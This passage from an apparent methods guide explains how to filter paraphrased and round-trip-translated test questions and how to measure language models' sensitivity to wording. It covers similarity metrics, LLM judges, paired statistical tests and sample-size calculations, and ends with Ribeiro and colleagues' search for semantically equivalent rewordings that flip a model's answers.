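Moon and colleagues found the same problem in 677 pairs of questions that other researchers had built to share most of their words. In one pair, the questions were about examples of the "deep web and dark web" and of the "dark web and deep web", which mean the same thing. In another, swapping "created" and "conserved" changed the meaning of a question about dark energy. BLEU ranked the pair with different meanings 119th for similarity and the true paraphrase 534th.

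Overlap is still useful for finding rewrites that barely differ from the original. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, also works for this. Neither measure shows whether the few words that changed were important.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a vector that a language model produces to represent a text. Testers compare the vectors u and v of two sentences by the cosine of the angle between them:

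similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Vectors pointing the same way score 1, often written as 100. The model has learned that "instantly" and "immediately" occur in similar contexts, so swapping them barely changes the vector, which is why the sentence about students scored so well. Ranking by this score also put the two question pairs in the right order, with the dark-web paraphrase 242nd and the altered dark-energy question 353rd.

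But the scores cluster near the top. The students' sentence scored 98.07, and 1,000 of the 1,997 round trips in its set scored higher. A threshold of 98 would keep the sentence, and a threshold of 98.1 would discard it along with about half the set.

Small words with a large effect on meaning are a more serious problem. Cao and colleagues give two pairs of sentences with opposite meanings. A filter would catch the pair that differed in "include" and "exclude", which had a similarity of only 40 percent, but the pair that differed in "at least" and "at most" had a similarity of 93 percent.

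They also translated 500 English descriptions of text patterns into Chinese and back with Google Translate, and two of them labelled each result as right or wrong. Even at the best threshold between 0 and 1, embedding similarity and edit distance each classified only 56 percent of the translations correctly, and BLEU 53 percent. Their own method, which converts each sentence into a formal pattern and compares the patterns, reached 60 percent. These sentences were full of quantifiers and logical relations, so the scores should be more accurate on ordinary questions. But a similarity threshold does little to filter out bad rewrites of the many test questions that contain "at least" or "only".

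Using several checks together catches more errors. Cao and colleagues found 213 mistranslations with their best single measure and 246 when they flagged every sentence that failed any of seven measures. False alarms also increased, so the balance between errors caught and false alarms improved by only 1 percent. About a quarter of the errors their method detected arose in the translation back into English, so a tester can't rely on checking the pivot sentence alone.

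### Swapped names and reversed polarity

Translation researchers have trained more elaborate metrics on human judgements of translation quality, and these might detect what plain embeddings miss. REBEAL, the November 2026 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, offers some evidence. They damaged human-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean in controlled ways, then scored the same machine translation against the clean and damaged versions. A good metric should give a lower score against the damaged version.

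The table shows how often the score rose instead. The last column compares the drop in score from reversing polarity (adding or removing a negation) with the drop from scrambling or removing letters in about 30 percent of the text.

| Metric | What it compares | Rose after reversed polarity | Rose after swapped names | Fall for polarity as a share of fall for typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Character sequences | 6% | 98% | 41% |
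| BERTScore | Word vectors | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| UniTE | Learned from ratings | 2% | 65% | 71% |
| xCOMET | Learned from ratings | 7% | 27% | 34% |
| MetricX-24 | Learned from ratings | 4% | 23% | 19% |

All five metrics usually penalised rewrites that reversed a sentence's polarity, but they penalised typos more, even though typos don't change the meaning. A threshold strict enough to exclude the reversals would also exclude many harmless rewrites.

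Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects swapped names. The two best, xCOMET and MetricX, did worse when fewer names changed. In the texts with the fewest swaps, swapping names raised xCOMET's score in 38 percent of cases and MetricX's in 30 percent. This matters because a translator will often corrupt just one name in a question.

The figures of 98 and 95 percent are doubtful, however, because replacing a name should reduce the number of characters that two texts share, yet chrF rose by an average of 43 points. In the German example that Kim and colleagues print, the clean sentence contains no name, and the "swapped" version inserts the name Weber and rewords most of the rest. If other items have the same fault, the rewording may explain much of the rise. The experiment gives testers a good reason not to trust these metrics with names, but it doesn't establish how often they fail.

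### Matching names and numbers exactly

A short program can list the names and numbers in the original and check that each one is in the rewrite. It will catch "Wright" becoming "Light" and "1,500" becoming "1.5", changes that may barely affect an embedding. Running the same check in reverse finds names that the translation added. If the gold answer is in the rewrite but was not in the original, the rewritten question probably reveals the answer.

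The program needs rules that allow harmless variation, such as "the US" for "the United States" or "12" for "twelve", or it will raise many false alarms. Kim and colleagues tried a related rule on errors that annotators had marked in translations. When a capitalised word from the source was missing from the translation, the marked error concerned a name only 18 percent of the time. Their rule compared two languages, and many names are correctly spelled differently in different languages. A tester should do much better because both texts are in English.

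Exact matching can't detect a change in how the names relate to each other. In one of Moon and colleagues' pairs, the first version describes Southport Tower as the first new tower at the southern end of the Macleod Trail, while the second keeps both names but describes Macleod Trail as the first new tower at the south end of Southport Tower. Matching also misses the change from "30 times less" to "30 times". Testers can extend the program to compare negations and quantifiers, but they should read each mismatched item before calling it an error, because "not until 1950" and "only in 1950" can mean the same thing.

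### Entailment in both directions

Testers can also use an entailment model to check whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If the model finds that they do, the two should mean the same thing. Testers need to check both directions because the original usually still implies a rewrite that drops a detail. For example, "The museum opened in May 1970" implies "The museum opened in 1970", but not the reverse. If the rewrite adds a detail instead, the original doesn't imply the rewrite.

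Questions are neither true nor false, so the tester has to turn them into statements first, usually by inserting the gold answer. With X standing for the answer, "Who was Dickens's host in Boston?" becomes "X was Dickens's host in Boston", and its faulty rewrite becomes "X was Dickens's guest in Boston". The model should classify neither statement as implying the other.

This check is stricter than the Brittlebench criterion, since it would reject the *Moby-Dick* question for losing its date. Artetxe and colleagues found that entailment models rely partly on shared words, so the check can also reject good paraphrases. It will tend to discard the rewrites that changed the wording most, which are the best tests of brittleness.

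### LLM judges

A tester can describe the criterion to an LLM judge in ordinary language, which none of the other automatic checks allow. The tester can also give the judge the gold answer to use. How well this works depends on what the tester asks and on whether anyone compares the verdicts with human judgments.

In the October 2026 paper on IBM's perturber toolkit, Tran paired edit distance with a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, which assessed 313 pairs of texts three times each. Edit distance was a safeguard against a judge that approves only near-copies, since such approvals are not evidence that it can recognise a paraphrase. Tran considered using embedding similarity instead, but found that it tracked the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.57) and so added little independent information. For edit distance the correlation was −0.37, which Tran calls nearly independent. That description is generous,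 because the judge still tended to reject texts that had changed more.

The judge could tell large changes from small ones, accepting on average 67 percent of the edits meant to preserve meaning and 15 percent of those meant to alter the content. But all the pairs came from six original texts, and nobody labelled them by hand, so the study can't show whether the judge or the embedding was right when they disagreed. In one of Tran's more worrying examples, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran prints only those opening words, and the rest may have restored the meaning, but a tester would want to check the full rewrite.

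Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether 2,400 altered questions had lost anything essential, and they compared this judge with people. GPT-5 flagged only five questions, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. In some of the five, an edit had split the words "greater than" or deleted an "of" that linked two quantities.

The 99.8 percent figure covers typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words, but not paraphrases or round trips. It may be too high even for typos. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94 percent of the time. If the judge passed nearly everything in that sample too, most disagreements must be questions that the judge accepted and the experts rejected. The real failure rate would then be closer to 6 percent than to 0.2 percent.

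The experts rated GPT-4o's paraphrases on a scale of 1 to 5, and about 98 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o also judged the paraphrases itself. It matched the experts' rounded average on 83 percent of items, which is not impressive when nearly all the ratings are one of two numbers.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, to check rewritten inputs for AI agents that use software tools. It scored 196 pairs from 1 to 5 and gave none of them a 1 or 2. It marked one rewrite down to 3 for turning "standard deviation" into "variance measure", and another for misspelling the names of a patient and a doctor. The first error would make the rewrite unusable in a statistics question, because a standard deviation of 3 is a variance of 9, but a tester who accepts every score of 3 or more would keep it.

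All 50 of the rewritten user requests received a perfect 5, including "What day is it today?" rewritten as "What is the date today?" The judge's stated reason was that both would need the same calendar tool. That score was right for Zhou and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an agent would choose the correct tool. In a question-answering test, however, "Saturday" would correctly answer the first question but not the second. Testers who borrow a judge's prompt from another study may therefore be checking for a different kind of similarity than their own test requires.

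In both of these studies, models from one company wrote the paraphrases and judged them, and a model may be too lenient with wording like its own. If the judge is instead related to the model under test, and neither understands an unusual but correct wording, the judge may reject rewrites that the tested model would have failed.

### Human review

People are good at spotting damage when they can compare texts side by side. Kim and colleagues showed native speakers a source sentence with a clean and a damaged translation, and the speakers preferred the clean one in 99.8 percent of cases. Reviewing round trips is harder because there is no clean rewrite to compare with, and reviewers' attention drifts when most of the items are fine. Even Romanou and colleagues' experts, who knew what to look for, agreed with each other only 89 percent of the time.

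A reviewer who has just read the original may also understand a garbled rewrite better than a fresh reader would. To avoid this, testers can show the rewrite alone, ask for an answer, and only then reveal the original question and the gold answer. Reviewers may not know the answer to a specialised question, but they can still write down what they think it means. Romanou and colleagues included some deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5 percent of the sample, to check that their reviewers were using the whole scale. Testers can also use bad paraphrases to measure how many errors a reviewer misses.

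### What a filter does to the score

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rewrites have changed the meaning of the original question. A model answers 80 percent of the other 900 correctly, and its answers to the 100 changed ones match the original answer key 30 percent of the time. Without a filter, it scores (720 + 30) / 1,000, or 75 percent, which makes its loss from paraphrasing look five points larger than it is.

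Now suppose a filter removes 80 of the bad rewrites and, by mistake, 90 of the good ones.

| | Good rewrites | Bad rewrites | Share bad | Score | False loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| After the filter | 810 | 20 | 2.4% | 78.8% | 1.2 points |

The false loss is the share of bad rewrites multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracy on good and bad ones, here 0.024 × 50 = 1.2 points. The gap differs between models. A model that mostly ignores the wording might match the old answer key on 60 percent of the bad rewrites, and its false loss would be only half a point. So a difference of less than a point between two models could come entirely from bad rewrites that the filter missed.

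This calculation assumes that the 90 good rewrites the filter removed were no harder than the other 810. Suppose instead that they were the most heavily reworded, and that the model scored 62 percent on them and 82 percent on the rest. Its accuracy over all 900 is still 80 percent. But after filtering, the model scores 80.7 percent on what remains, even with 20 bad rewrites still in the set. The filter has hidden some of the model's brittleness, which can't be detected from the final score.

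Bad rewrites are also more common among the wrong answers than in the set as a whole. After the first filter, the model gets 162 good rewrites and 14 bad ones wrong, so 8 percent of its apparent failures are false, although only 2.4 percent of the items are bad. A reviewer's time is therefore best used on the items whose answers changed.

### A procedure for filtering and auditing

1. Write down the criterion before running any model under test. The gold answer must still be correct, the necessary information must still be there, and the rewrite must not reveal the answer.
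2. Remove empty, truncated and wrong-language output with a program. Use edit distance to set aside rewrites that came back unchanged, and report how many there were.
3. Compare names, numbers, negations and quantifiers. Have a person read the mismatches and repair the simple ones.
4. Use embedding similarity to decide what to read first, starting with the lowest scores. Don't discard anything on that score alone.
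5. Give an LLM judge the original, the rewrite, the gold answer and the criterion. Choose a judge unrelated to the translator and the tested models, and try it on at least 100 items that people have already labelled, including some known errors. Record how many bad rewrites it accepts and how many good ones it rejects.
6. Read a sample of the rejected rewrites. If many are good and heavily reworded, loosen the filter or send such cases to a person.
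7. Fix the final set, then run every model on the same items.
8. Audit the flips, the items on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Add an equal number of items that didn't flip, drawn at random from the same set. Mix the two groups and hide the model's answers, so that reviewers can't tell which is which. Two people should judge each item separately and then discuss their disagreements.
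9. Estimate how many bad rewrites remain. Suppose 80 of 830 items flipped, and the reviewers reject 12 of these and 1 of the 80 that didn't flip. Scaling the second result up to all 750 unflipped items gives about 9 more, so roughly 21 of the 830 items, or 2.5 percent, are bad. A single rejection is a shaky basis for that estimate, and a larger sample of unflipped items would improve it.

The check includes unflipped items because an overstable model can gain marks by giving the same answer after a rewrite that changed the meaning. Removing only the invalid failures would leave those undeserved marks in place and make the model look more robust than it is.

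## Scoring the model on original and rewritten questions

Once the rewrites are final, the tester gives the model both versions of every question and marks each answer right or wrong. The table shows invented results for 500 items.

| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 382 | 118 | 500 |

### Accuracy, flips and agreement

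On the 500 questions, accuracy falls from 80.0 percent with the original wording to 76.4 percent with the rewrites. Thirty answers flip from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The difference between these counts, 18, gives the net loss of 3.6 points, and their sum, 42, means that 8.4 percent of the answers flipped.

Plain counts are the best way to report the flips in each direction. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) instead gives the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right. In the example, 30 right answers became wrong and only 12 wrong answers became right, so rewriting lowered the score. The shares, 7.5 percent (30 of 400) and 12 percent (12 of 100), might suggest that rewriting helped. The second share is larger because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

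Agreement is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer to both versions, right or wrong. Suppose the model gave two different wrong answers on 20 of the 88 items it got wrong twice. Then its answer changed on 62 items in total, and agreement is 87.6 percent. Testers can measure agreement without gold answers.

Published "flip rates" often measure this kind of change, but their definitions differ. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count a multiple-choice question as flipped if the chosen option changes anywhere in a set of reorderings. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models on yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. Under either definition, trying more versions can raise the figure but not lower it.

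A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines the answers a model gives when the options are listed in two different orders. The method made answers more consistent, but partly by making the model choose the same wrong option more consistently.

Accuracy also limits how many answers can change. If a question has one right answer and the model's answer changes, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Ok and colleagues show that if a model's average accuracy over K versions of each question is A, the share of questions whose answer changes can't exceed K × (1 − A). A model that averages 98 percent over two versions can change its answer on at most 4 percent of questions. A weaker model that changes 8 percent is less consistent, but that may only reflect its lower accuracy.

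### Why a net change near zero can hide many flips

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then changed the labels on the answer options and asked again. It scored 39 out of 50 each time, but five right answers had become wrong, five wrong answers had become right, and one wrong answer had changed to a different wrong answer. They chose this case as an illustration after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often gains and losses cancel exactly.

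Tran reports something similar for an edit that swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there". The edit had a near-zero net effect on every model tested, but around fifty of each model's answers changed.

Someone choosing between two models by average accuracy can mostly ignore flips that cancel out, but these flips matter to people who rely on individual answers, because correcting one person's answer doesn't help another person whose answer became wrong.

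Many flips come from questions on which the model was nearly undecided. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French test questions and tested six models. For each model, it took the questions the model had originally answered correctly and sorted them by the gap in probability between the model's two leading answers. In all six, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the most flips to a wrong answer. A question on which the model is split 51 to 49 can flip because of the new wording, or because the model would have answered the original question differently on a second try.

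### An exact sign test on the 42 flips

If the wording made no difference and all the flips came from randomness in the model's answers, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. The sign test asks how often 42 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12:

p = 2 × [C(42,0) + C(42,1) + … + C(42,12)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.008

C(42,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 42 flips, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 126 tests, so a real loss is the better explanation. The calculation doesn't use the 458 items that didn't flip.

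A small p-value doesn't show whether brittleness or mistranslation caused the loss.

The test also fails if the tester rewrites only the questions that the model got right. The score on those questions cannot rise, so even repeating them unchanged would seem to lower accuracy if the model's answers vary between runs. Iyyer and colleagues counted broken items this way in 2018. That did little harm with a trained classifier, which normally gives the same output for the same text, but it is much riskier with a language model that samples its answers.

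### The paired bootstrap

The sign test gives evidence of a loss but not its likely size. For that, testers can use the paired bootstrap:

1. Score each item +1 if the answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise.
2. Draw 500 items at random from the 500, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average their scores to get a net loss.
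4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

Each draw takes an item's two answers together, which is why the method is called paired. For a simple net loss, a formula gives nearly the same answer. With f for the share flipped, d for the net loss and N for the number of items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

SE = √[(f − d²) / N] = √[(0.084 − 0.0013) / 500] ≈ 1.3 points

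The 95 percent interval is the net loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.1 to 6.1 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as results from different sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points and the interval would run from −1.5 to 8.7 points, which includes zero loss.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the bootstrap, the sign test and the formula lead to the same conclusion when there are plenty of flips. They can differ when there are few. In the study by Lin and colleagues, one model had 12 losses and 4 gains on 169 round-tripped questions. The bootstrap interval for the drop in accuracy, 0.6 to 9.5 points, excluded zero, but the sign test gave p = 0.077, so the result is only suggestive.

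Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the bootstrap as unnecessary for plain averages and recommends it only for complicated scores or sampling schemes. Round-trip tests often involve one or the other. For example, a tester who wants to know whether model A is more brittle than model B can compute both losses on each resampled set of questions and look at the range of the difference. A significant loss for A and a non-significant one for B don't show that A is more brittle, since the losses may be as close as 3.0 and 2.4 points.

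### Worst-case accuracy over several rewrites

When each question has several rewrites, a tester can report worst-case accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly in every version. GPT-4o answered 39 of Satla and Nagaraj's 50 questions correctly in their original form, but only 31 in all three forms (original, relabelled and reordered).

The measure suits systems that must never fail on an ordinary rewording, but it falls as the tester adds rewrites, even when the wording has no effect. The three invented models in the table all have 90 percent accuracy on every version, and wording affects none of them.

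| Versions tried | Same 10% of questions always wrong | 20% of questions are coin tosses, the rest always right | Every question has a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 35% |

The figure in the last column is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of versions. Asking the original question ten times would lower worst-case accuracy from 90 to 35 percent, the same drop that would sound alarming if it were reported over ten rewrites.

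Real scores fall steeply as well. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), when only the worst paraphrase counts, the average score for Llama-2-70B-chat drops from 29.2 with one paraphrase to 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven. When only the best paraphrase counts, it rises from 29.2 to 54.9. These figures alone don't show how much of the spread is due to wording.

A tester who reports worst-case accuracy should therefore state the number of versions and also compute it on the same number of repeats of the original question. Average accuracy over all versions doesn't have this problem, but it can't show whether errors are concentrated in a few questions or spread over many.

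*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes a compromise called strong accuracy. An item scores zero if the first answer is wrong, and otherwise scores the share of all versions on which the model gives that answer. The model with a 10 percent chance of error on every question would have a strong accuracy of 82 percent over ten versions.

### What to resample together

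The 2,500 comparisons from five rewrites of each of 500 questions are not independent, because a model that is unreliable on a fact may fail on all five rewrites of the question about it. The bootstrap should therefore treat each question as a cluster and draw whole questions, each with all its versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples its paraphrased questions this way.

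A rough formula shows what is at stake. If each question has m rewrites and the results within a question have correlation ρ, the comparisons are worth about

N × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 500 questions, five rewrites and a correlation of 0.5, that is 2,500 / 3, or about 830. The extra rewrites help, but much less than 2,000 new questions would.

Questions that share a passage should also be treated as a cluster. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large with clustering (1.34 against 0.44 points). For MGSM, where the ten translations of each problem form a cluster, it was nearly twice as large. A round-trip test on SQuAD should resample whole passages, with all their questions and the rewrites of those questions.

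Results from several models tested on the same rewrites are also not independent, because one mistranslated question can cause all the models to answer wrongly. Lin and colleagues ran three models on two round-tripped benchmarks. Five of the six combinations showed a loss and one showed no change. If losses and gains were equally likely and the five results were independent, the chance of five losses would be 3 percent, but Lin and colleagues rejected that calculation because the models had answered the same items. They instead resampled 296 questions, keeping the three models' results for each question together. The average loss was 2.2 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 4.4. When they left out the model whose answers were hardest to read, the interval included zero.

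The tester can resample questions to estimate how the result might change with different ones. To claim something about language models in general, the tester also needs to treat related models as a group. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how rewording the instructions affects LLM judges, found that counting models from one developer as independent made its results look 1.4 to 1.6 times as precise as they were. Resampling can't show what a different translator would have done, so the tester needs a second set of rewrites to find out.

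### Dividing the variance between questions and wordings

Romanou and colleagues use a different summary in Brittlebench. They score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then divide the variance of all the scores into two parts. With D for the question and P for the wording,

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is item difficulty, the variance between the questions' average scores. The second is sensitivity to wording, the average variance in scores between versions of the same question. They define brittleness as the second part's share of the total variance. The small invented example below uses the original and three rewrites of each question.

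| Question | Original | Via French | Via German | Via Chinese | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

For answers scored 0 or 1, the variance is the average times one minus the average, so question 2 has 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The calculation then goes:

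- **Total:** half of the 16 answers are right, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- **Wording:** (0 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0) / 4 = 0.09375.
- **Difficulty:** the four averages differ from 0.5 by 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the mean of the squares of these is 0.15625.
- **Brittleness:** 0.09375 / 0.25 = 37.5 percent.

The two parts add up to the total. Accuracy is 50 percent in every column, so the net change is zero for every pivot language, but more than a third of the variance comes from changes within questions.

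Because brittleness is a share of the total variance, it can rise when the model improves. If the model learned to answer question 4 correctly in all four wordings, the total variance would drop to 0.1875 and brittleness would rise to 50 percent, although the model would be no more sensitive to wording. Testers who use the score should also report the wording variance.

Romanou and colleagues ran each model once on each version of a question. They state that a single run can't separate the effect of wording from the model's own randomness, so their wording share is an upper limit. In the table, for example, the model may get question 2 right three times in four however it is worded.

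Their appendix gives the division for repeated runs, with R for the run:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The middle term is now the effect of wording after averaging over runs, and the last is the variation between runs on the same text. With five runs, a fifth of the variance between runs remains in the averages. Wang split the variance of score differences between models in a similar way and found that failing to correct for this remainder left an estimate about 70 percent off, even with 2,000 questions.

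### Repeating the original questions

The most useful control is to ask the original questions again with nothing changed. Suppose a second run on the 500 invented items produces 20 flips, about ten in each direction. Then 4.0 percent of items flip without any rewriting, so only about 4.4 points of the 8.4 percent flip rate can be attributed to the rewrites. The net loss of 3.6 points hardly changes, because the random flips roughly cancel.

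*Compared to What?* (2026) treats this variation as a noise floor that any effect of changing a prompt must exceed. The tester can also check the analysis by comparing two runs on identical text. If the software keeps reporting a significant loss when the runs are repeated, the software or the procedure is at fault.

In the GPT-4o example, 11 answers changed after relabelling, but four changed when Satla and Nagaraj repeated the question unchanged. For 41 model versions, they measured how many more answers changed after relabelling than after a repeat. In one group of 18, the excess was 6.7 answers per hundred. In another group of 13, whose temperature they left unset, it was 0.7, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.5. Without the repeats, a tester could have mistaken ordinary randomness in the second group for sensitivity to labels.

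Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, it will answer correctly every time at temperature zero. A rewrite that slightly lowers the first probability can then make it answer wrongly every time. Averaged over many runs at the normal temperature, the same change would lower the item's score by only a few points.

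Miller recommends averaging several runs of each question instead. In his worked example, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If a multiple-choice model answers immediately with a letter, the tester can skip the repeats and record the probability it gives to the right letter. The tester can then also detect a rewrite that lowers this probability, say from 0.9 to 0.6, without changing the model's answer.

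### Readable answers and identical prompts

A program usually has to extract the model's choice from its output, and sometimes the program fails. Suppose that, out of 500 question pairs, it can read 495 answers to the originals but only 480 answers to the rewrites. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the 15 extra failures could account for up to three percentage points of the loss. Testers should report the share of readable answers for each version, and compute the loss both with unreadable answers counted as wrong and with any pair containing one left out.

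Excluding responses can also hide changes in a model's answers. *PSF-Med* excluded between 3.2 and 8.7 percent of responses, often because the model had hedged with words such as "possibly". A model that answered "yes" to one wording and "possibly" to another would not be counted as having changed its answer.

Everything else in the prompt should be identical, including the instructions and layout. If only the question has been rewritten, the options should be identical too. A small formatting error can produce a convincing but false result. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues had a language model reword Chinese test items to make them sound more natural. The reworded options kept their letters and the software added letters again, so options began "A. A." in one version of the test but not the other. In an early draft, they reported that the rewording had affected Chinese-developed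 and American models differently. That difference disappeared after they fixed the labels and excluded one model whose answers had become mostly unreadable.

### How many items a test needs

The number of items needed depends mostly on how many of them flip. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true net loss d at the usual 5 percent significance level, the formula is approximately

N = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

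where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the 80 percent chance. For a loss of two points, d is 0.02.

| Share of items that flip | Items needed to detect a two-point loss |
|---|---|
| 4% | about 780 |
| 8.4% | about 1,640 |
| 15% | about 2,940 |

With 500 items and 8.4 percent of them flipping, a tester would detect a true two-point loss only about one time in three, so finding "no significant loss" is weak evidence that the model is robust. Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many items, so detecting a one-point loss would take more than 6,500.

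These figures assume one rewrite per question and independent questions. The test needs more questions if several share a passage, and fewer if the tester averages repeated runs, because averaging removes some of the random flips. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation and can also correct for making many comparisons. That correction matters when the tester tries several models and pivot languages. In ten independent tests of models that lose no accuracy, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level is 40 percent.

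A larger sample can't remove the false loss from bad rewrites, however precisely it measures the total.

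## Finding the wordings that break a model, and retraining on them

A test with one rewrite per question estimates how often an ordinary rewording changes a model's answer. Developers who want to repair the model need examples of the wordings that make it fail. To find them, they can generate many rewrites of each question and try them one at a time until the answer changes. The share of questions on which this search succeeds can't be compared with the loss of accuracy in a one-rewrite test, because each extra rewrite is another chance to find a failure. Each one also adds a chance that the answer changes only because a mistranslation changed the question's meaning.

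Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, developed a systematic way to find wordings that break a model. They also generalized individual failures into rules, such as "replace 'What is' with 'What's'", so that developers can see what to fix.

### Scoring the candidates

Ribeiro and colleagues translated questions into Portuguese and French and combined the two languages' predictions when translating back. This gave them P(x′ | x), the probability of getting the rewrite x′ from the original x. They wanted to use it to measure whether x′ is a good paraphrase, but the raw probability can't be compared between sentences.

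Suppose question A has dozens of good paraphrases. They share the probability between them, so a perfect one may get only 0.02, and the unchanged question 0.04. Question B has hardly any good paraphrases. It comes back unchanged with probability 0.60, and a poor rewrite gets 0.03. On raw probability, the poor rewrite of B beats the perfect rewrite of A. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided by the probability of getting the original back:

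S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

The rewrite of A now scores 0.5 and the rewrite of B scores 0.05. The score is capped at 1 when a rewrite is more probable than the original.

To set a minimum score, they asked crowd workers which candidates meant the same as their originals, then chose the threshold of 0.0008 because it best separated the two groups. A rewrite could therefore be up to 1,250 times less likely than the original and still count as equivalent. The probability of a sentence is a product over its words, so each unusual choice lowers it. A rewrite could pass with two changes that each make the sentence 30 times less likely, but not with three. The score thus favours small edits, even when a larger one would keep the meaning.

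The translation systems produce a list of candidate paraphrases, and the program tries them on the model until the answer changes or the scores fall below the threshold. The search needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals. Asked about a picture, one model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?" and the ungrammatical "How color is tray?"

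*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) applies a similar search to dialogue systems, using the most probable round-trip translations through Czech and Spanish.

### From one failure to a rule

A developer can't read thousands of separate failures, so Ribeiro and colleagues looked for search-and-replace rules that cause many of them. "What is" and "What's" go through the procedure like this:

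1. **Find a failure.** BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, correctly answered "What is the NASUWT?" (a British teachers' union) with "Trade unions". Asked "What's the NASUWT?", it answered "Teachers in Wales".
2. **Propose rules.** The smallest change that turns one question into the other is "What is" → "What's". The program also tries versions with a neighbouring word, such as "What is the" → "What's the", and versions that replace words with their grammatical class. One of these contracts "is" after any word like "what" or "who". Another replaces "What" and any present-tense verb ending in -s with "What's".
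3. **Filter.** The program applies each rule to the other questions and keeps it only if at least 90 percent of the results should be equivalent to the originals. "What" → "Which" fails here, because it produces questions such as "Which is he doing?"
4. **Select for coverage.** The program picks the rule whose failures have the highest total score, then the rule that adds most to that total, and so on. Contracting "is" after "what" or "who" causes every failure that "What is" → "What's" causes, so after choosing the broader rule the program gains nothing from the narrower one.
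5. **Ask a person.** Someone reads examples of each selected rule and accepts or rejects it.

In symbols, the fourth step looks for a limited set of rules R that maximises

Σ_x max_{r in R} S(x, r(x)) × F(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the question after applying rule r, and F is 1 if the new question is equivalent and changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Because of the inner maximum, a question counts only once, however many rules break it. Finding the best set is impractical, but picking rules one at a time guarantees at least 63 percent of the best possible total.

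The 90 percent requirement allows some bad rewrites. As written, the rule for "What" and a verb would also turn "What causes tides?" into "What's tides?"

### How many answers the rules change

The table gives the share of a model's correct answers that became incorrect after each replacement. BiDAF answered questions about SQuAD passages, and the picture model chose among four options.

| Task | Replacement | Right answers lost |
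|---|---|---|
| Reading | "What" + verb → "What's" | 2% |
| Reading | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 1% |
| Reading | "What" + verb → "So what" + verb | 2% |
| Reading | "?" → "??" | 3% |
| Pictures | "Who is", "What has" → "Who's", "What's" | 3.3% |
| Pictures | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 3.9% |
| Pictures | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
| Pictures | "Where is", "How is" → "Where's", "How's" | 2.1% |

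The four picture rules together changed more than 10 percent of the predictions. Questions beginning with "which" probably caused trouble because the picture model's training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". Ribeiro and colleagues attributed the trouble with "colour" to American training data.

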